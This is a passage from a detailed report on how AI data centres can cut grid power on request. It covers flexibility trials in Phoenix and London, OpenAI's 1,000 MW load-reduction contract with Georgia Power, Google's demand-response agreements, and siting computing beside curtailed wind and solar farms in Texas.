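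He wrote two months before the EPRI test appeared, but his argument offers an answer to its main finding. The alliance counts batteries and on-site generators as well as slower computing, so a site could cut its grid power by 90% without cutting its computing by 90%. The depth of cut that Johnson and colleagues report would then determine how much backup equipment a site needs, and the data centre may have to build a plant in place of the grid. They anticipate this argument and reply that such equipment would run for only a few hours a year, which makes its power very expensive, and would come from the same overstretched suppliers.

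Sivaram would reply that private gas plants are worse, because a plant that runs all year needs more of the same scarce equipment than backup does, and the utility loses a customer who would have helped to pay for its network. This is a good argument for flexible connections over private gas plants. It gives less support to the figure of 100 GW, because both studies require more than "moderate" flexibility at that scale, with new load having to fall by more than half in over 20 hours a year.

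The location problem is harder to answer, because a battery in Virginia does not create headroom in California. Faster connections could draw some developers to regions with more headroom, but those who want to be near existing sites would still queue in Virginia. Santen's EPRI paper, *A Proposed Framework to Assess Headroom for Integrating Data Centers*, describes how planners could measure headroom region by region. Planners would first estimate the risk of shortage under many combinations of weather and breakdowns, then simulate the grid's lines and plants hour by hour, examine faster swings in demand, and finally check the power flows at each site. At every step they would compare flexible and inflexible data centres.

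Backers and critics largely agree on what a contract would need. Sivaram told Axios that a site should get a faster or larger connection only if its cuts are "verifiable and enforceable" (Harder 2026, *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*). Johnson and colleagues want contracts to state the depth, frequency and duration of cuts, because a promise to give up 0.25% of a year's energy specifies none of these. Construction Dive reports that the remaining dispute is over control, with utilities wary of relying on cuts they do not direct and data-centre operators in a hurry to connect.

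## Cutting the power of a running AI cluster: trials in Phoenix and London, and a contract in Georgia

Data centres can use the grid's spare capacity only if they can cut their power when the utility asks. Emerald AI, the start-up that campaigns for flexible connections, has tested software for this on small AI clusters in Phoenix, London and northern Virginia. In July 2026 OpenAI promised Georgia's main utility far larger cuts, of up to 1,000 MW, at a campus it has yet to finish.

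### How a cluster lowers its power

The utility or grid operator sends the data centre an instruction that sets the size of the cut, when it starts, how long it lasts, and how quickly power should ramp down and back up. Control software turns this into a power limit for the cluster. Each job has a priority, and the software predicts how much power it would save by slowing that job and how much speed the job would lose. It picks a combination of slowdowns that meets the limit, then keeps monitoring power use and adjusting.

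The quickest method is to cap the power of each chip. A GPU that reaches its cap lowers its clock speed and voltage. Power depends on the clock speed and the square of the voltage, so lowering both slightly cuts power by a larger percentage than speed. The job keeps running, and software can change the cap almost instantly. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) measured the slowdown on NVIDIA's A100 chips, which draw up to 400 W. Jobs slowed modestly at caps near 400 W and more sharply below that. At medium caps, training a model from scratch slowed more than inference or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data).

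Pausing a job cuts power more, but the job makes no progress until it resumes, and its chips still draw idle power unless the operator switches them off. A training job also has to save its state in a checkpoint before it stops, or it loses the work done since the last one. The software can instead take away some of a job's GPUs and let it continue on the rest, which also requires a checkpoint.

How well these methods work depends on the kind of computing:

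- Batch work, such as running a model over a million documents, splits into independent pieces, so an operator can delay it easily.
- A training run can wait too, but its chips exchange results at every step and the slowest one sets the pace. The operator has to slow all of them together or stop the run.
- A live service such as a chatbot has users waiting for answers. The operator can send their requests to another site, but only if that site has spare chips.

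A data centre can also keep its chips running at full speed by replacing grid power with batteries or generators, but this requires more equipment. Batteries respond quickly but run out and have to recharge, whereas generators can run for as long as they have fuel.

For short and rare events, slowing the chips is much cheaper than buying generators. A 1 GW site that gave up a quarter of its computing for three hours would lose 750 MWh of work, or about $500,000 of equipment life at $685 per MWh. Generators to cover the same 250 MW would cost around $250 million, which is nearly 500 times as much. This leaves out the sales a live service would lose, which can be worth many times more than the equipment time.

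### Phoenix, May 2025

The Phoenix trial used 256 A100 GPUs in an Oracle data centre, which together draw about 100 kW at most. Two local utilities, Arizona Public Service and Salt River Project, required the cluster to cut its power by 25% from its average level and hold the cut for three hours, taking 15 minutes to ramp down and another 15 to ramp back up. They also required its power to stay below the earlier level afterwards, because a rush of delayed work could create a new peak.

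The cluster met these requirements on 1 May, during Arizona Public Service's peak, and on 3 May, during Salt River Project's. It also replayed an emergency from August 2020, when a power plant in California failed during extreme weather. The software cut power by 15% and then by a further 10%.

Emerald AI designed four mixes of work with the software company Databricks, using small open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With advice from its partners, it sorted the jobs into four tiers. Jobs in the strictest tier could not slow, while those in the others could lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their average speed over three to six hours. Depending on the mix, jobs in the most flexible tier ran on 44–63% of the servers, and those in the strictest tier on 0–44%.

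Over 33 experiments and 212 jobs, the cluster always met its power target and every job stayed within its allowance. This was easier to achieve because about half the servers ran jobs with an allowance of 50%. Capping alone gave the best average speed. Pausing jobs, starting with the most flexible, affected the fewest. Combining capping and pausing, in proportion to each job's allowance, was a good compromise.

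The 25% cut was in the power used by the GPUs, as measured by their own sensors. Processors, storage, networking and cooling also use power. In a large fleet run by the Chinese company Alibaba, GPU jobs account for about two-thirds of the power used by the computing equipment, so a 25% cut in their power would lower a site's total by only about 17%, even if cooling power fell in proportion. Emerald AI had also measured how each job responded to power limits before the trial, which an operator with constantly changing work could not always do.

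### London, December 2025

The London trial addressed both weaknesses. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 130 kW cluster of 96 newer NVIDIA chips at a site run by the cloud company Nebius. Meters on the equipment racks checked the readings from the chips, and the software did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish.

Over five days, EPRI and the British network company National Grid sent the cluster 22 instructions containing more than 200 separate power targets, which press reports usually describe as more than 200 events. The cluster met every target, sometimes with no warning. One test copied the surge in demand when football viewers switch on their kettles during a break in the match. Another copied the sudden loss of generation after a lightning strike in 2019, and the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds.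 According to Diario TI's *OpenAI lanza en Estados Unidos un programa para aliviar la red eléctrica*, the trade press gave the time as about 30 seconds. In other tests the cluster cut its power by 40% in about a minute.

The partners also asked for cuts of 10–40% lasting two to ten hours, though the deepest cut did not necessarily last the longest. During a ten-hour test, the software slowed or delayed lower-priority jobs while the highest-priority ones ran at nearly full speed. The work included fine-tuning, training on several kinds of data and batch inference, none of which has a user waiting for a reply.

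Williams and colleagues tested live service separately, with two 60 kW clusters of 80 GPUs each, in Ashburn, Virginia, and in Chicago. They capped each Ashburn GPU at 375 W for three hours, and a load balancer moved about 10% of the requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. Users of the Ashburn cluster would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for a reply to begin, which few would notice. But the requests came from a testing tool, and Chicago had spare capacity to handle them.

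Moving computing work from Ashburn to Chicago can relieve the power lines around Ashburn, but it does little for PJM's region-wide shortage of power plants, because PJM serves both places.

Everyone who ran these trials stood to gain from a good result. Emerald AI sells the software and wrote most of both papers. Its investors include NVIDIA, whose chip sales depend on customers finding power. Oracle and Nebius rent out computing. Utilities can sign up large customers sooner if those customers are flexible, but they bear the risk if a promised cut fails, so they had reason to set demanding tests. The Phoenix paper later appeared in *Nature Energy*. The power targets are easy to verify, and there is little reason to doubt that the clusters met them.

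### How far the results carry

A 1 GW data centre is more than 7,000 times the size of the London cluster. Williams and colleagues accept that a large site would have to coordinate its computing, cooling and electrical systems. The mix of jobs may matter more than the size. In Phoenix the software could choose among six to eight jobs at any time and slow the least urgent ones. If a whole campus trains one model, there is only one job to slow, and the company that owns that job may consider it more urgent than any of its other work.

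Alibaba's records give a better idea of how much work in a large fleet can stop. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) uses a public record of 155,410 GPUs in 17 clusters over 185 days. The record lists the type and priority of each job but has no power readings, so Li estimated power from the kind of chip, how busy it was and what work it was doing. The estimate for the whole fleet was 55.8 MW, with a likely range of 46–69 MW.

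Low-priority jobs, which Alibaba's scheduler can already interrupt, used about 20% of the power that went to GPU jobs. Stopping them all would save 6 MW if the chips were also switched off, but only 3.55 MW, or 6.35% of the fleet's total power, if the chips stayed on and idle.

A grid operator can't plan around an average, because it needs to know how much the data centre can cut when the call comes. Li defines the dependable cut as

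the largest k for which q × C ≥ k in all of the next h hours, for at least 95% of possible starting hours

where C is the power that low-priority jobs would release in a given hour, h is the length of the event, and q is the share of that power the operator actually manages to cut. The table assumes that q is 1, meaning that every low-priority job stops on request.

| Length of the cut | Dependable cut | Share of the fleet's power | Overestimate from using the average share |
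|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.51 MW | 4.5% | 17% |
| 4 hours | 2.32 MW | 4.2% | 25% |
| 24 hours | 1.95 MW | 3.5% | 47% |

If the operator could stop only half of the jobs on request, every figure would halve. The record cannot show the actual share, q, because nobody asked Alibaba to cut its power. Combining clusters helps, since one may have plenty of low-priority work when another has little. The dependable four-hour cut is 38% of the average for a typical single cluster and 66% for 13 clusters together. The combined figure would reach 73% if the clusters varied independently, but they tend to be busy or quiet at the same times.

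The fleet also has to catch up on paused work. Li calculates that recovering from a four-hour cut would take about 4.5 hours at slightly higher power, so the operator could accept at most about 20 such cuts a week. That is enough for most grids, where strained hours are rare, but two cuts on the same day could come too close together for the fleet to recover in between.

These figures are far below the shares that some grid studies assume. Assuming that 20% of a site's power is flexible overstates the dependable cut in Alibaba's record by a factor of 3.5 to 4.5, and assuming that all of it is flexible overstates the cut by a factor of 18 to 22. In Li's rough calculation for the southern part of MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, Alibaba's level of flexibility raised the room for new load from 1.68 GW to 1.81 GW. Assuming 20% flexibility raised it to 2.11 GW, and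 assuming 100% raised it to 3.05 GW.

Li's estimate is a poor guide to what a data centre could do if a faster grid connection depended on it. It excludes high-priority training and batch inference, which used another 33% of the power for GPU jobs. Alibaba had no reason to interrupt this work, but an AI company might do so for a few dozen hours a year if that got a campus running a year earlier. Including this work brings the flexible share to about 54%, close to the 56% of servers that ran flexible jobs in the least flexible Phoenix mix. Li's estimate therefore differs from the Phoenix figure mostly because of which jobs are counted as ones an operator is willing to slow. Li says the trace should not be treated as universal, since other companies have different work and rules.

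Even with this broader definition, the cuts are too small for the hours when the grid is most strained. If Alibaba stopped all of this work across its fleet and switched off the idle chips, the fleet's total power use would fall by about 30%, not counting any saving in cooling. In grid models, cuts of over 90% are needed during a few hours a year.

Software can still make some of the cuts. Suppose a site must cut its grid power by 90% in three hours of the year and by up to 30% in another 60. It could slow its chips during the 60 hours, and switch to backup power or shut down for the other three. This would avoid running generators during the 60 hours, but the site would still need enough backup equipment for the deepest cut, or a customer that accepts an occasional outage.

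### The Georgia contract

The largest published promise by a single AI campus to cut its power use is in Georgia, where the utility Georgia Power has a monopoly over its territory and is regulated by the state's Public Service Commission. The contract is a retail sale under state authority, so it avoids the conflict over jurisdiction that ended PJM's plan to cut power to new loads first.

On 22 July 2026 Georgia Power (2026) announced a 25-year agreement with OpenAI for a campus in Effingham County, near Savannah, that will need about 3,200 MW, roughly the output of three reactors at the state's Vogtle nuclear plant. Diario TI reports that the power will arrive in stages between 2028 and 2032. OpenAI will pay the full cost of the infrastructure and service, and will reduce load by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high. Georgia Power expects to build fewer new plants as a result.

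The deal followed Georgia Power's December 2025 settlement with the Commission's staff over the utility's plan to add power plants for data centres. According to Mondaq's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power's Major Generation Expansion*, the settlement required the utility to discuss flexible contract terms with large customers and report back.

#### Who approved it

Georgia Power must send contracts with data centres above 100 MW to the Commission's staff at least 30 days before signing, and the staff can object, according to The Current's *PSC deadline arrives for Georgia Power's 3.2 gigawatt OpenAI data center contract* (2026). The elected commissioners do not have to vote. AJC's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026) reports that the staff had planned to object before Georgia Power obtained more time. The utility and the staff restarted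 the 30-day review from 27 July instead of 15 July and signed a joint statement on 26 August, about an hour before the new deadline.

A day later, Georgia Power's director of regulatory affairs filed the signed contract for 3,210 MW as a trade secret "in its entirety" (Haswell, 2026). The environmental group NRDC and two other organisations had asked the staff to reject the contract unless it protected other customers, and to publish its main terms, including the rules on load reduction and early exit (NRDC, 2026). They also wanted the commission to vote on very large contracts. Campaigners accepted that the joint statement improved protection for customers but objected that the staff had approved the deal without a vote (Winckler, *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract*). Commissioners from both parties supported the deal.

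#### What customers were promised

In the joint statement, the staff of the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026) and Georgia Power agreed that if a data centre leaves early, the utility will not try to recover the lost revenue from customers who use less than 100 MW. It will first reduce the loss by counting exit payments, sales of the freed capacity and gains from its other data-centre contracts. The Commission will decide who pays any remaining shortfall, possibly including other large customers.

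This protects households if a data centre leaves, but the protection is less clear if a campus stays and uses less power than planned. In that case households depend on the minimum bill, the amount OpenAI owes even if it uses little power. The groups wanted this bill to cover at least 80% of the contracted capacity, but its actual level is secret. The 25-year term is longer than the 20 years they asked for.

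The way Georgia divides the cost of power plants may matter more. The state assigns it according to each customer class's demand during the 12 monthly peaks, and the groups warned that households could end up paying roughly half the cost of new plants built for OpenAI. If OpenAI cut its demand during those peaks, large customers would be assigned a smaller share and households could pay even more, unless the Commission counted the campus at its full size, as Texas regulators have proposed for large loads there.

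After the approval, Georgia Power (2026) projected that its customers would save about $950 million a year from 2029, or $2.847 billion over three years, including at least $15 a month for a typical household, up from an earlier promise of $8.50. These figures depend on revenue from all its data-centre contracts and on expected future growth, so they don't measure the value of OpenAI's flexibility, which the utility has not put a figure on.

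The $15 also depends on Georgia Power signing enough large contracts to cover the new plants the Commission has already approved. Basic rates for 2029–31 would then be $15 lower than otherwise, but higher fuel or storm costs could still push bills up, as The Current's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026) explains. The utility has agreed to assume a minimum amount of data-centre revenue when it sets those rates, so it should bear the loss during those years if the revenue falls short.

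#### What nobody has tested

Neither company has said how often Georgia Power can call for a cut, for how many hours a year, or with how much notice. The joint statement contains no terms on load reduction.

| | Phoenix | London | Effingham County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 100 kW (chips only) | 130 kW | 3,200 MW |
| Deepest cut | 25% | 40% | Up to 31% promised |
| Longest cut | 3 hours | 10 hours | Not public |
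| Notice | Planned in advance | None to several minutes | Not public |
| Status | Tested | Tested | Power due from 2028 |

The promised cut is proportionally within the range shown in the London trial, but about 19,000 times larger in megawatts. How easily OpenAI can deliver it depends on what computing the campus runs. If its work resembled Alibaba's, low-priority jobs could dependably provide only about 130 MW of the cut for four hours, and the other 870 MW would have to come from slowing more important work or from batteries and generators. A campus used mainly for training could make the whole cut by slowing or pausing its training runs.

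The cost to OpenAI looks small. If Georgia Power called for the full 1,000 MW cut for 100 hours a year and OpenAI stopped chips to provide it, OpenAI would lose about $70 million of equipment time, compared with about $19 billion a year in depreciation on the whole campus's equipment. Georgia Power could avoid building around 1 GW of plants, worth some $2.5 billion by Goldman Sachs's cost estimate, but only if it trusts the cut enough to leave those plants out of its plans. If OpenAI then failed to cut its power use on the hottest afternoon of the year, the state would be short of about as much power as one Vogtle reactor produces.

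Who controls the cut is therefore an important missing detail. Georgia Power says it will be able to reduce the energy it delivers, which suggests that it can enforce the cut itself. In the trials, the utilities sent a request and Emerald AI's software carried it out. A utility that can disconnect a site itself can be surer of getting the reduction, but a sudden disconnection could interrupt live services and damage equipment, so OpenAI would want to reduce its use before the utility acted.

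The other 2,200 MW needs supply even at the peak. OpenAI acknowledges that flexible use cannot replace new power plants and lines, according to NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026). In a filing to FERC, OpenAI had also argued that data centres paired with generation and flexible demand could support the grid in emergencies.

On 2 November OpenAI announced that it would seek similar terms for its future American campuses under its Grid Protectors Program. It plans to agree with each utility on how much power a campus can cut, how quickly and for how long, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand*. Effingham is the only campus it has named so far. The programme also responds to public opposition. ServerNews' *«Защитники энергосети»* cites a Gallup poll from March 2026 in which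 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area.

### Google's agreements and the industry alliance

Google had already promised a similar amount of load reduction across several states. Particle.news' *Google Builds 1-Gigawatt Demand-Response Cushion Into U.S. Utility Contracts*, a summary of press reports that cites Reuters, lists agreements with Indiana Michigan Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy. Together they cover up to 1 GW, which Google can provide by reducing or moving computing work, including machine learning. Google's *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* gives faster grid connections as one of the company's reasons.

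Spreading its promised power cuts over many sites limits the damage if one of them fails to respond. Google can also move work from a strained grid to one with spare power, while OpenAI can move work away from Effingham only if it has spare chips elsewhere. But each utility can count only on the sites in its own area, so none of the five gets a full gigawatt. Google runs its own live services as well as training, and its agreements do not show how much of the cut would come from AI, so the five utilities could be relying partly on ordinary computing that is easier to move.

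The AI Energy Management Alliance, which Google co-founded in September 2026, aims to make such arrangements common. The other founders are Emerald AI and its investor NVIDIA, so the alliance's claims about flexibility need outside checks. The alliance could help most by getting utilities and data centres to agree on one way to measure a cut. The London trial used Flex MOSAIC, an EPRI classification that sorts large loads by the kind of flexibility they offer. Li proposes that contracts state how long a cut will last, how reliable it is, what share of the promised power tests have confirmed, and how long the site needs to recover.

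Tests on full-size sites would also have to measure the whole building's power use, because chip sensors miss cooling and other equipment. Effingham will not receive power until 2028. Google's sites may provide evidence sooner if Google or its utilities publish how much power the sites cut and how often they were asked to cut it.

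## Computing beside wind and solar farms in West Texas

Companies can also get around a crowded grid by putting computers next to wind and solar farms whose output ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, curtails for lack of transmission lines. Bitcoin miners have done this for years, and Google is building an AI campus beside a wind farm in the Texas Panhandle.

### How much wind and solar output Texas wastes

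ERCOT curtailed 9.8 TWh of wind and solar output in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2020, according to S&P Global's *Renewable energy curtailment offers a surplus opportunity for Texas data centers* (2026). ERCOT's *2025 State of the Grid* (2026) reports that customers on the grid used 488 TWh, so the curtailed output equalled about 2% of consumption. S&P Global's research arm estimates that data centres on the grid used about 45 TWh in 2025, so in theory the surplus could have supplied more than a fifth of their power.

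The surplus varies over the year, from 1.9 TWh in March (an average of 2.6 GW) to 145 GWh in August (0.2 GW), when air conditioners use nearly everything the farms produce. It also comes in short bursts. At 1 p.m. on 21 June 2025, ERCOT (2025) curtailed 8.4 GW while wind and solar output set a record of 47 GW. Wind farms still account for most of the surplus, but the solar share grew from under 15% in 2020 to nearly 42% in 2025.

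*A First Look at Node-Level Curtailment of Renewable Energy and its Implications* (Maji, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) compared what 281 Texas wind and solar plants could have produced in each 15-minute interval of 2023 with what ERCOT told them to produce. A fifth of the plants accounted for 77% of the wasted energy, and about two-thirds of those plants were in the west of the state. Seventy percent of all the plants were curtailed for less than 10% of the year. The median curtailment lasted 15 minutes, although a few wind farms lost output for more than a week without a break.

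Maji and colleagues also used prices to find the cause of the waste. If the price at a plant matched the average for its part of the state, they concluded the whole area had too much power. If the two differed, they blamed a full transmission line. By this test, congestion caused 93.4% of the waste. The test probably overstates congestion somewhat, because one full line can make prices differ across the area even when the area would have had a surplus anyway. Still, a new data centre in Dallas would use little of this power, because the full lines could not carry it there.

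Surplus power is not always free. When ERCOT curtailed a plant, the median price there was $15.10 per MWh, compared with $21.10 at other times. When a plant lost at least 5 MWh to curtailment in 15 minutes, the median price was minus $1.50. Negative prices are common in the Panhandle, where there is a lot of wind and little demand.

A data centre in the Panhandle does not automatically pay those prices. Most customers in Texas pay a price averaged over a large zone, and the Panhandle shares its zone with the Permian Basin, where oil and gas producers push prices up. To get the local price, a data centre generally has to connect on the wind farm's side of the meter or register as a load that ERCOT can control.

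### Why a steady load can use so little of it

A 1.1 GW load running all year would use about 9.8 TWh. In August 2025, surplus wind and solar power could have met at most about a sixth of that load's demand, even if it had been connected to every wind and solar farm in Texas.

In practice a data centre can draw power from only one farm or a few neighbouring ones. Among the most heavily curtailed fifth of plants, the median loss on a day with any curtailment was 25.5 MWh, enough to run a 1 MW data centre for a day. The largest daily loss was 9.7 GWh, enough for 400 MW. A 1 MW data centre would therefore leave most of the surplus unused, but a 400 MW one would be idle for most of the year.

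Maji and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that new demand at only a fifth of the plants could use 77% of the wasted energy, if that demand is large and can start and stop with the surplus. Connecting one data centre to several farms would help, because nearby farms often lose output at different times. Only 0.5% of pairs of wind farms within 50 miles of each other had closely matching periods of curtailment. But someone would have to build private lines to connect them, and slow line-building caused most of the surplus.

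### What free power is worth

Equipment that runs only on free power costs K/u per MWh (its hourly cost divided by its utilisation). Running all year on grid power at price p, it costs K + p. The two are equal when

u = K / (K + p)

At a K of $685 and a power price of $50, free power would have to be available for 93% of the year, or about 8,170 hours, to break even. A site beside a farm with surplus power for 10% of the year would pay $6,850 for each MWh of computing, over nine times the $735 it would pay on the grid. With Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, at $47 billion per GW, the break-even share rises to almost 96%.

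Cheaper equipment can stand idle for longer and still pay for itself. The table also gives rough estimates for Bitcoin-mining machines and old GPUs. A modern Bitcoin-mining machine draws about 3.5 kW and costs a few thousand dollars, so the estimate assumes $1.5 million per MW, including a simple building, spread over five years. For old GPUs whose purchase cost the owner has already written off, the estimate includes only a building and its electrical equipment, at $10 million per MW spread over 15 years.

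| Equipment | K per MWh | Break-even utilisation | Cost per MWh at 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI servers | $685 | 93% | $6,850 |
| Written-off GPUs | $76 | 60% | $760 |
| Mining machines | $34 | 41% | $340 |

Even cryptocurrency-mining machines would need free power for about 3,600 hours a year, but in 2023 over half the wind farms and nine-tenths of the solar farms had surplus power for less than 876 hours.

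Old GPUs are still worth running on ordinary power, so they are less suited to running only on surplus power than they seem. Suppose an A100, the chip in Emerald AI's Phoenix trial, uses 600 W including its share of cooling and other equipment, and rents for only 10 cents an hour. It would bring in about $170 per MWh of electricity used, so its owner would lose income by switching it off whenever power cost $50 per MWh.

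A site with a grid connection would therefore buy surplus power when it was available and ordinary power the rest of the time. If surplus were free for 10% of the year and power cost $50 per MWh in the other hours, the average price would be $45. The $5 saving is about 6% of a miner's costs but only 0.7% of an AI company's.

### What Bitcoin miners do in Texas

Bitcoin miners run machines that make enormous numbers of guesses, and the network rewards correct ones with new coins. No users are waiting for the results and the work needs no saved state, so a miner can stop within seconds and lose only the coins it would have earned. If a miner earns $80 of Bitcoin per MWh, it is better off stopping whenever power costs more than that, whereas an AI site would stop only at extreme prices.

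Miners with fixed-price contracts can also sell their power back to the market when prices are high. In August 2023, during a heatwave, the mining company Riot Platforms reported $31.7 million in power and demand-response credits, over three times the value of the Bitcoin it mined that month. Such months have become less likely. ERCOT added a shortage payment to the energy price in 1,458 hours in 2022, averaging $36.90 per MWh, but in only 57 hours in 2025, averaging $2.26 (McDonald, 2026, *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT*). By then, new solar farms and batteries had more than doubled the reserves available to the grid in an average hour, from about 5 GW in 2016–22 to over 11 GW.

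ERCOT also pays some large electricity users to be ready to cut their consumption. In December 2025, its day-ahead market paid an average of $1.72 to $3.75 per megawatt of reserve per hour, depending on the service (ERCOT, 2026). A 100 MW cryptocurrency mine that sold its whole load as reserve at $3.75 all year would earn $3.3 million, about 7.5% of a $44 million power bill.

Transmission charges are a stronger reason to stop computing. A large customer that cuts its load at the grid's summer peaks saves very roughly $65,000 per MW a year. For a miner, that is worth about $7 per MWh when spread over a year's electricity use. An AI site that stopped for 50 hours to be sure of missing the peaks would lose about $34,000 of equipment time per MW, so it might gain too, unless it had customers for those hours. The regulators' proposed change to these charges would remove most of this saving.

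Miners therefore mostly run on grid power all year and stop for a few expensive hours. That helps the grid in a shortage but does little to use up surplus wind. In 2023 the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie simulated the Texas market for The New York Times and estimated that mining had raised the state's power bills by nearly 5%, or $1.8 billion a year. The non-profit WattTime estimated for the same investigation that 34 large American mines caused as much carbon pollution as 3.5 million petrol cars. The mining industry disputed the findings. The price effect may have shrunk since then, because extra demand raises prices less when supply is plentiful. Emissions are harder to avoid, because a mine that runs nearly all year uses most of its power when its local farm has no surplus and a gas plant often has to produce more.

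### Buying power from the farm next door

Owners of wind and solar farms have good reason to sell their surplus to a neighbour. Most of their long-term contracts pay only for energy that reaches the grid, so the owners earn nothing when ERCOT curtails their output, as Modo Energy's *The Curtailment Crisis* (2025) explains. A farm that qualifies for the federal tax credit would also earn $30 for each extra MWh it produced and sold.

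Soluna, a company that builds data centres at renewable plants, has several sites in Texas, only one of them in the west. That site, Project Dorothy, draws on a 150 MW wind farm, and S&P Global reports that it is designed to use output that ERCOT would otherwise curtail. Project Kati, in the far south, will use 166 MW beside the 273 MW Las Majadas wind farm. The Texas Tribune reports that half of that power is for Bitcoin and half for AI and other heavy computing. A third project will sit beside a 114 MW solar farm in the north-east.

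Most of the power at a site like Kati cannot be surplus. If Las Majadas produces 40% of its maximum output on average, a typical figure for a good Texas site, it could generate about 960 GWh a year. Texas wind farms lost 4.0–4.9% of their potential output each year between 2020 and 2025. At that rate, Las Majadas would lose at most 47 GWh a year. Running all year, Kati would use 1,454 GWh, so the surplus would cover about 3% of its demand. Even if the farm lost a fifth of its output, the surplus would cover only 13%. The rest would be wind power that the farm could have sold to the grid, or power from the grid.

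Such a site can still save money, mainly on delivery. An executive at DPO, which runs a data centre at a wind farm, told S&P Global that his company could pay the farm "a couple extra dollars per MWh" because it avoided charges for moving power across the grid. DPO also used the farm's existing substation. These savings don't depend on the farm having surplus power. They come partly at the expense of other customers, who lose the wind power and may have to pay a larger share of the cost of the lines.

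### Google's campus in Armstrong County

The largest test of this arrangement is the Goodnight campus in Armstrong County, about 30 miles south-east of Amarillo. The developer Crusoe began building it in 2025, and Google has since taken control of the main site. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* (2026) projects that its six buildings will hold 1,006 MW of computing equipment by late 2027, at a cost of $38.1 billion. Epoch AI expected the first building to start running in mid-December 2026, but ERCOT's pause on switching on large data centres may delay it.

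Four of the buildings will share a grid connection with Goodnight Wind, a 265.5 MW farm that opened in 2024. Their demand of about 525 MW is nearly twice the farm's maximum output, so they will need the grid even when the wind is strong. Assuming again that the farm averages 40% of its maximum, it would supply an average of 106 MW, a fifth of their demand. If ERCOT would otherwise have curtailed a tenth of the farm's output, about twice the usual share for Texas wind, that surplus would supply about 2% of their demand.

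The other two buildings will run on gas alone, according to Cleanview. New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix* reports that the developers first planned the campus around wind and solar power and added gas turbines and batteries later. The gas plant would have 933 MW of turbines and could emit up to 4.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion*. Google has a contract for the wind power but told Wired that it had no "contract in place" for the gas turbines, according to Latitude Media. With all six buildings running, wind would supply roughly a tenth of the campus's power and surplus wind about 1%.

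The state's September pause on data-centre permits delayed the gas plant's air permit, according to the industry directory Baxtel (*Crusoe*). In late September, *Google's Goodnight Data Centers* (Trinetti, 2026) reported that the developers had pipeline capacity from December but had not settled the permit or the water supply.

#### The dispute over shutdowns

The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved the first 265 MW of the grid load in April 2026 by a 5–0 vote and the other 260 MW in July. It required both loads to stop drawing grid power within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction from ERCOT, without compensation. The loads may not sell reserves to ERCOT or join its paid programmes for reducing load (White & Case, *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, 2026).

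The developers objected that 525 MW of computing would have to stop to free at most 265.5 MW of wind power, and perhaps none on a still day. The Commission replied that if only one load stopped, the other would use the farm's output and keep it from the grid. This argument is weak, because cutting a megawatt of demand helps the grid as much as supplying another megawatt. Stopping the first load alone would relieve the grid by as much as the farm can ever produce. ERCOT argued more convincingly that companies could otherwise pair a huge load with a token generator and keep most of the load running through an emergency.

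Crusoe also argued that its servers need at least an hour to shut down safely, and that a faster shutdown could damage hardware and destroy unsaved work. The Commission treated this as a commercial risk that the developers had accepted in exchange for an early connection. It asked ERCOT to give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". Chris Talley of GridTracker told Utility Dive that such a site now essentially needs enough backup to carry its whole load, though he called this an untested assumption. Cleanview lists 519 MW of diesel generators at Goodnight, almost as much as the site's grid load.

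The conditions cost Google little compared with the equipment. At December 2025 prices, selling the whole 525 MW as reserves all year would earn $8–17 million, while the servers using that much power lose about $3.2 billion in value a year. A 10-hour emergency shutdown would waste under $4 million of equipment time. Emergencies have also been rare lately. McDonald reports that ERCOT's reserves have not fallen below 3 GW since 2023. Emergencies could become more frequent if data centres connect faster than new power plants.

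In return, the developers got approval for each load in about six months, while developers in ERCOT's first group study are still waiting for results. The wind farm's most valuable contribution to Google may therefore be its existing grid connection.

### Adding batteries, solar or gas

A data centre could try to raise its utilisation by storing surplus power in batteries, but it would have to compete for that power with batteries that serve the grid. Those can charge when power is cheapest and sell it in the evening, when prices are high. Texas had 13.9 GW of grid batteries in early 2026, able to store 22.9 GWh, according to pv magazine USA's *ERCOT BESS interconnection applications drop 50% in H2 2025* (2026). Charging them fully once a day would take 8.4 TWh a year, nearly as much as ERCOT curtailed in 2025, though many of them are far from the curtailed power. New transmission lines would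 also shrink the surplus, and S&P Global warns that a data centre built around it could become a stranded investment.

A developer can avoid depending on surplus power by building enough solar panels and batteries to run a data centre day and night. Google and Intersect, an energy developer that Google bought in March 2026, are planning a data centre in Haskell County beside 640 MW of solar panels and 1.3 GWh of batteries, according to PV Tech. The batteries could supply about 100 MW through a 13-hour winter night. If the panels average 28% of their maximum output over the year, they would produce about 180 MW, so over 40% of their output would be wasted if a 100 MW data centre were their only customer. At the same ratio, a 1 GW data centre would need 13 GWh of batteries and 6.4 GW of solar panels, more than a sixth of the solar capacity now on the ERCOT grid.

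In late 2024 analysts at the payments company Stripe, the software company Paces and the developer Scale Microgrids published a design for powering off-grid sites in the south-western United States with solar panels, batteries and backup gas generators. They estimated that power would cost about $109 per MWh with solar meeting 90% of demand, compared with $86 from gas turbines alone. Both estimates predate the recent rush for turbines, which has probably narrowed the gap.

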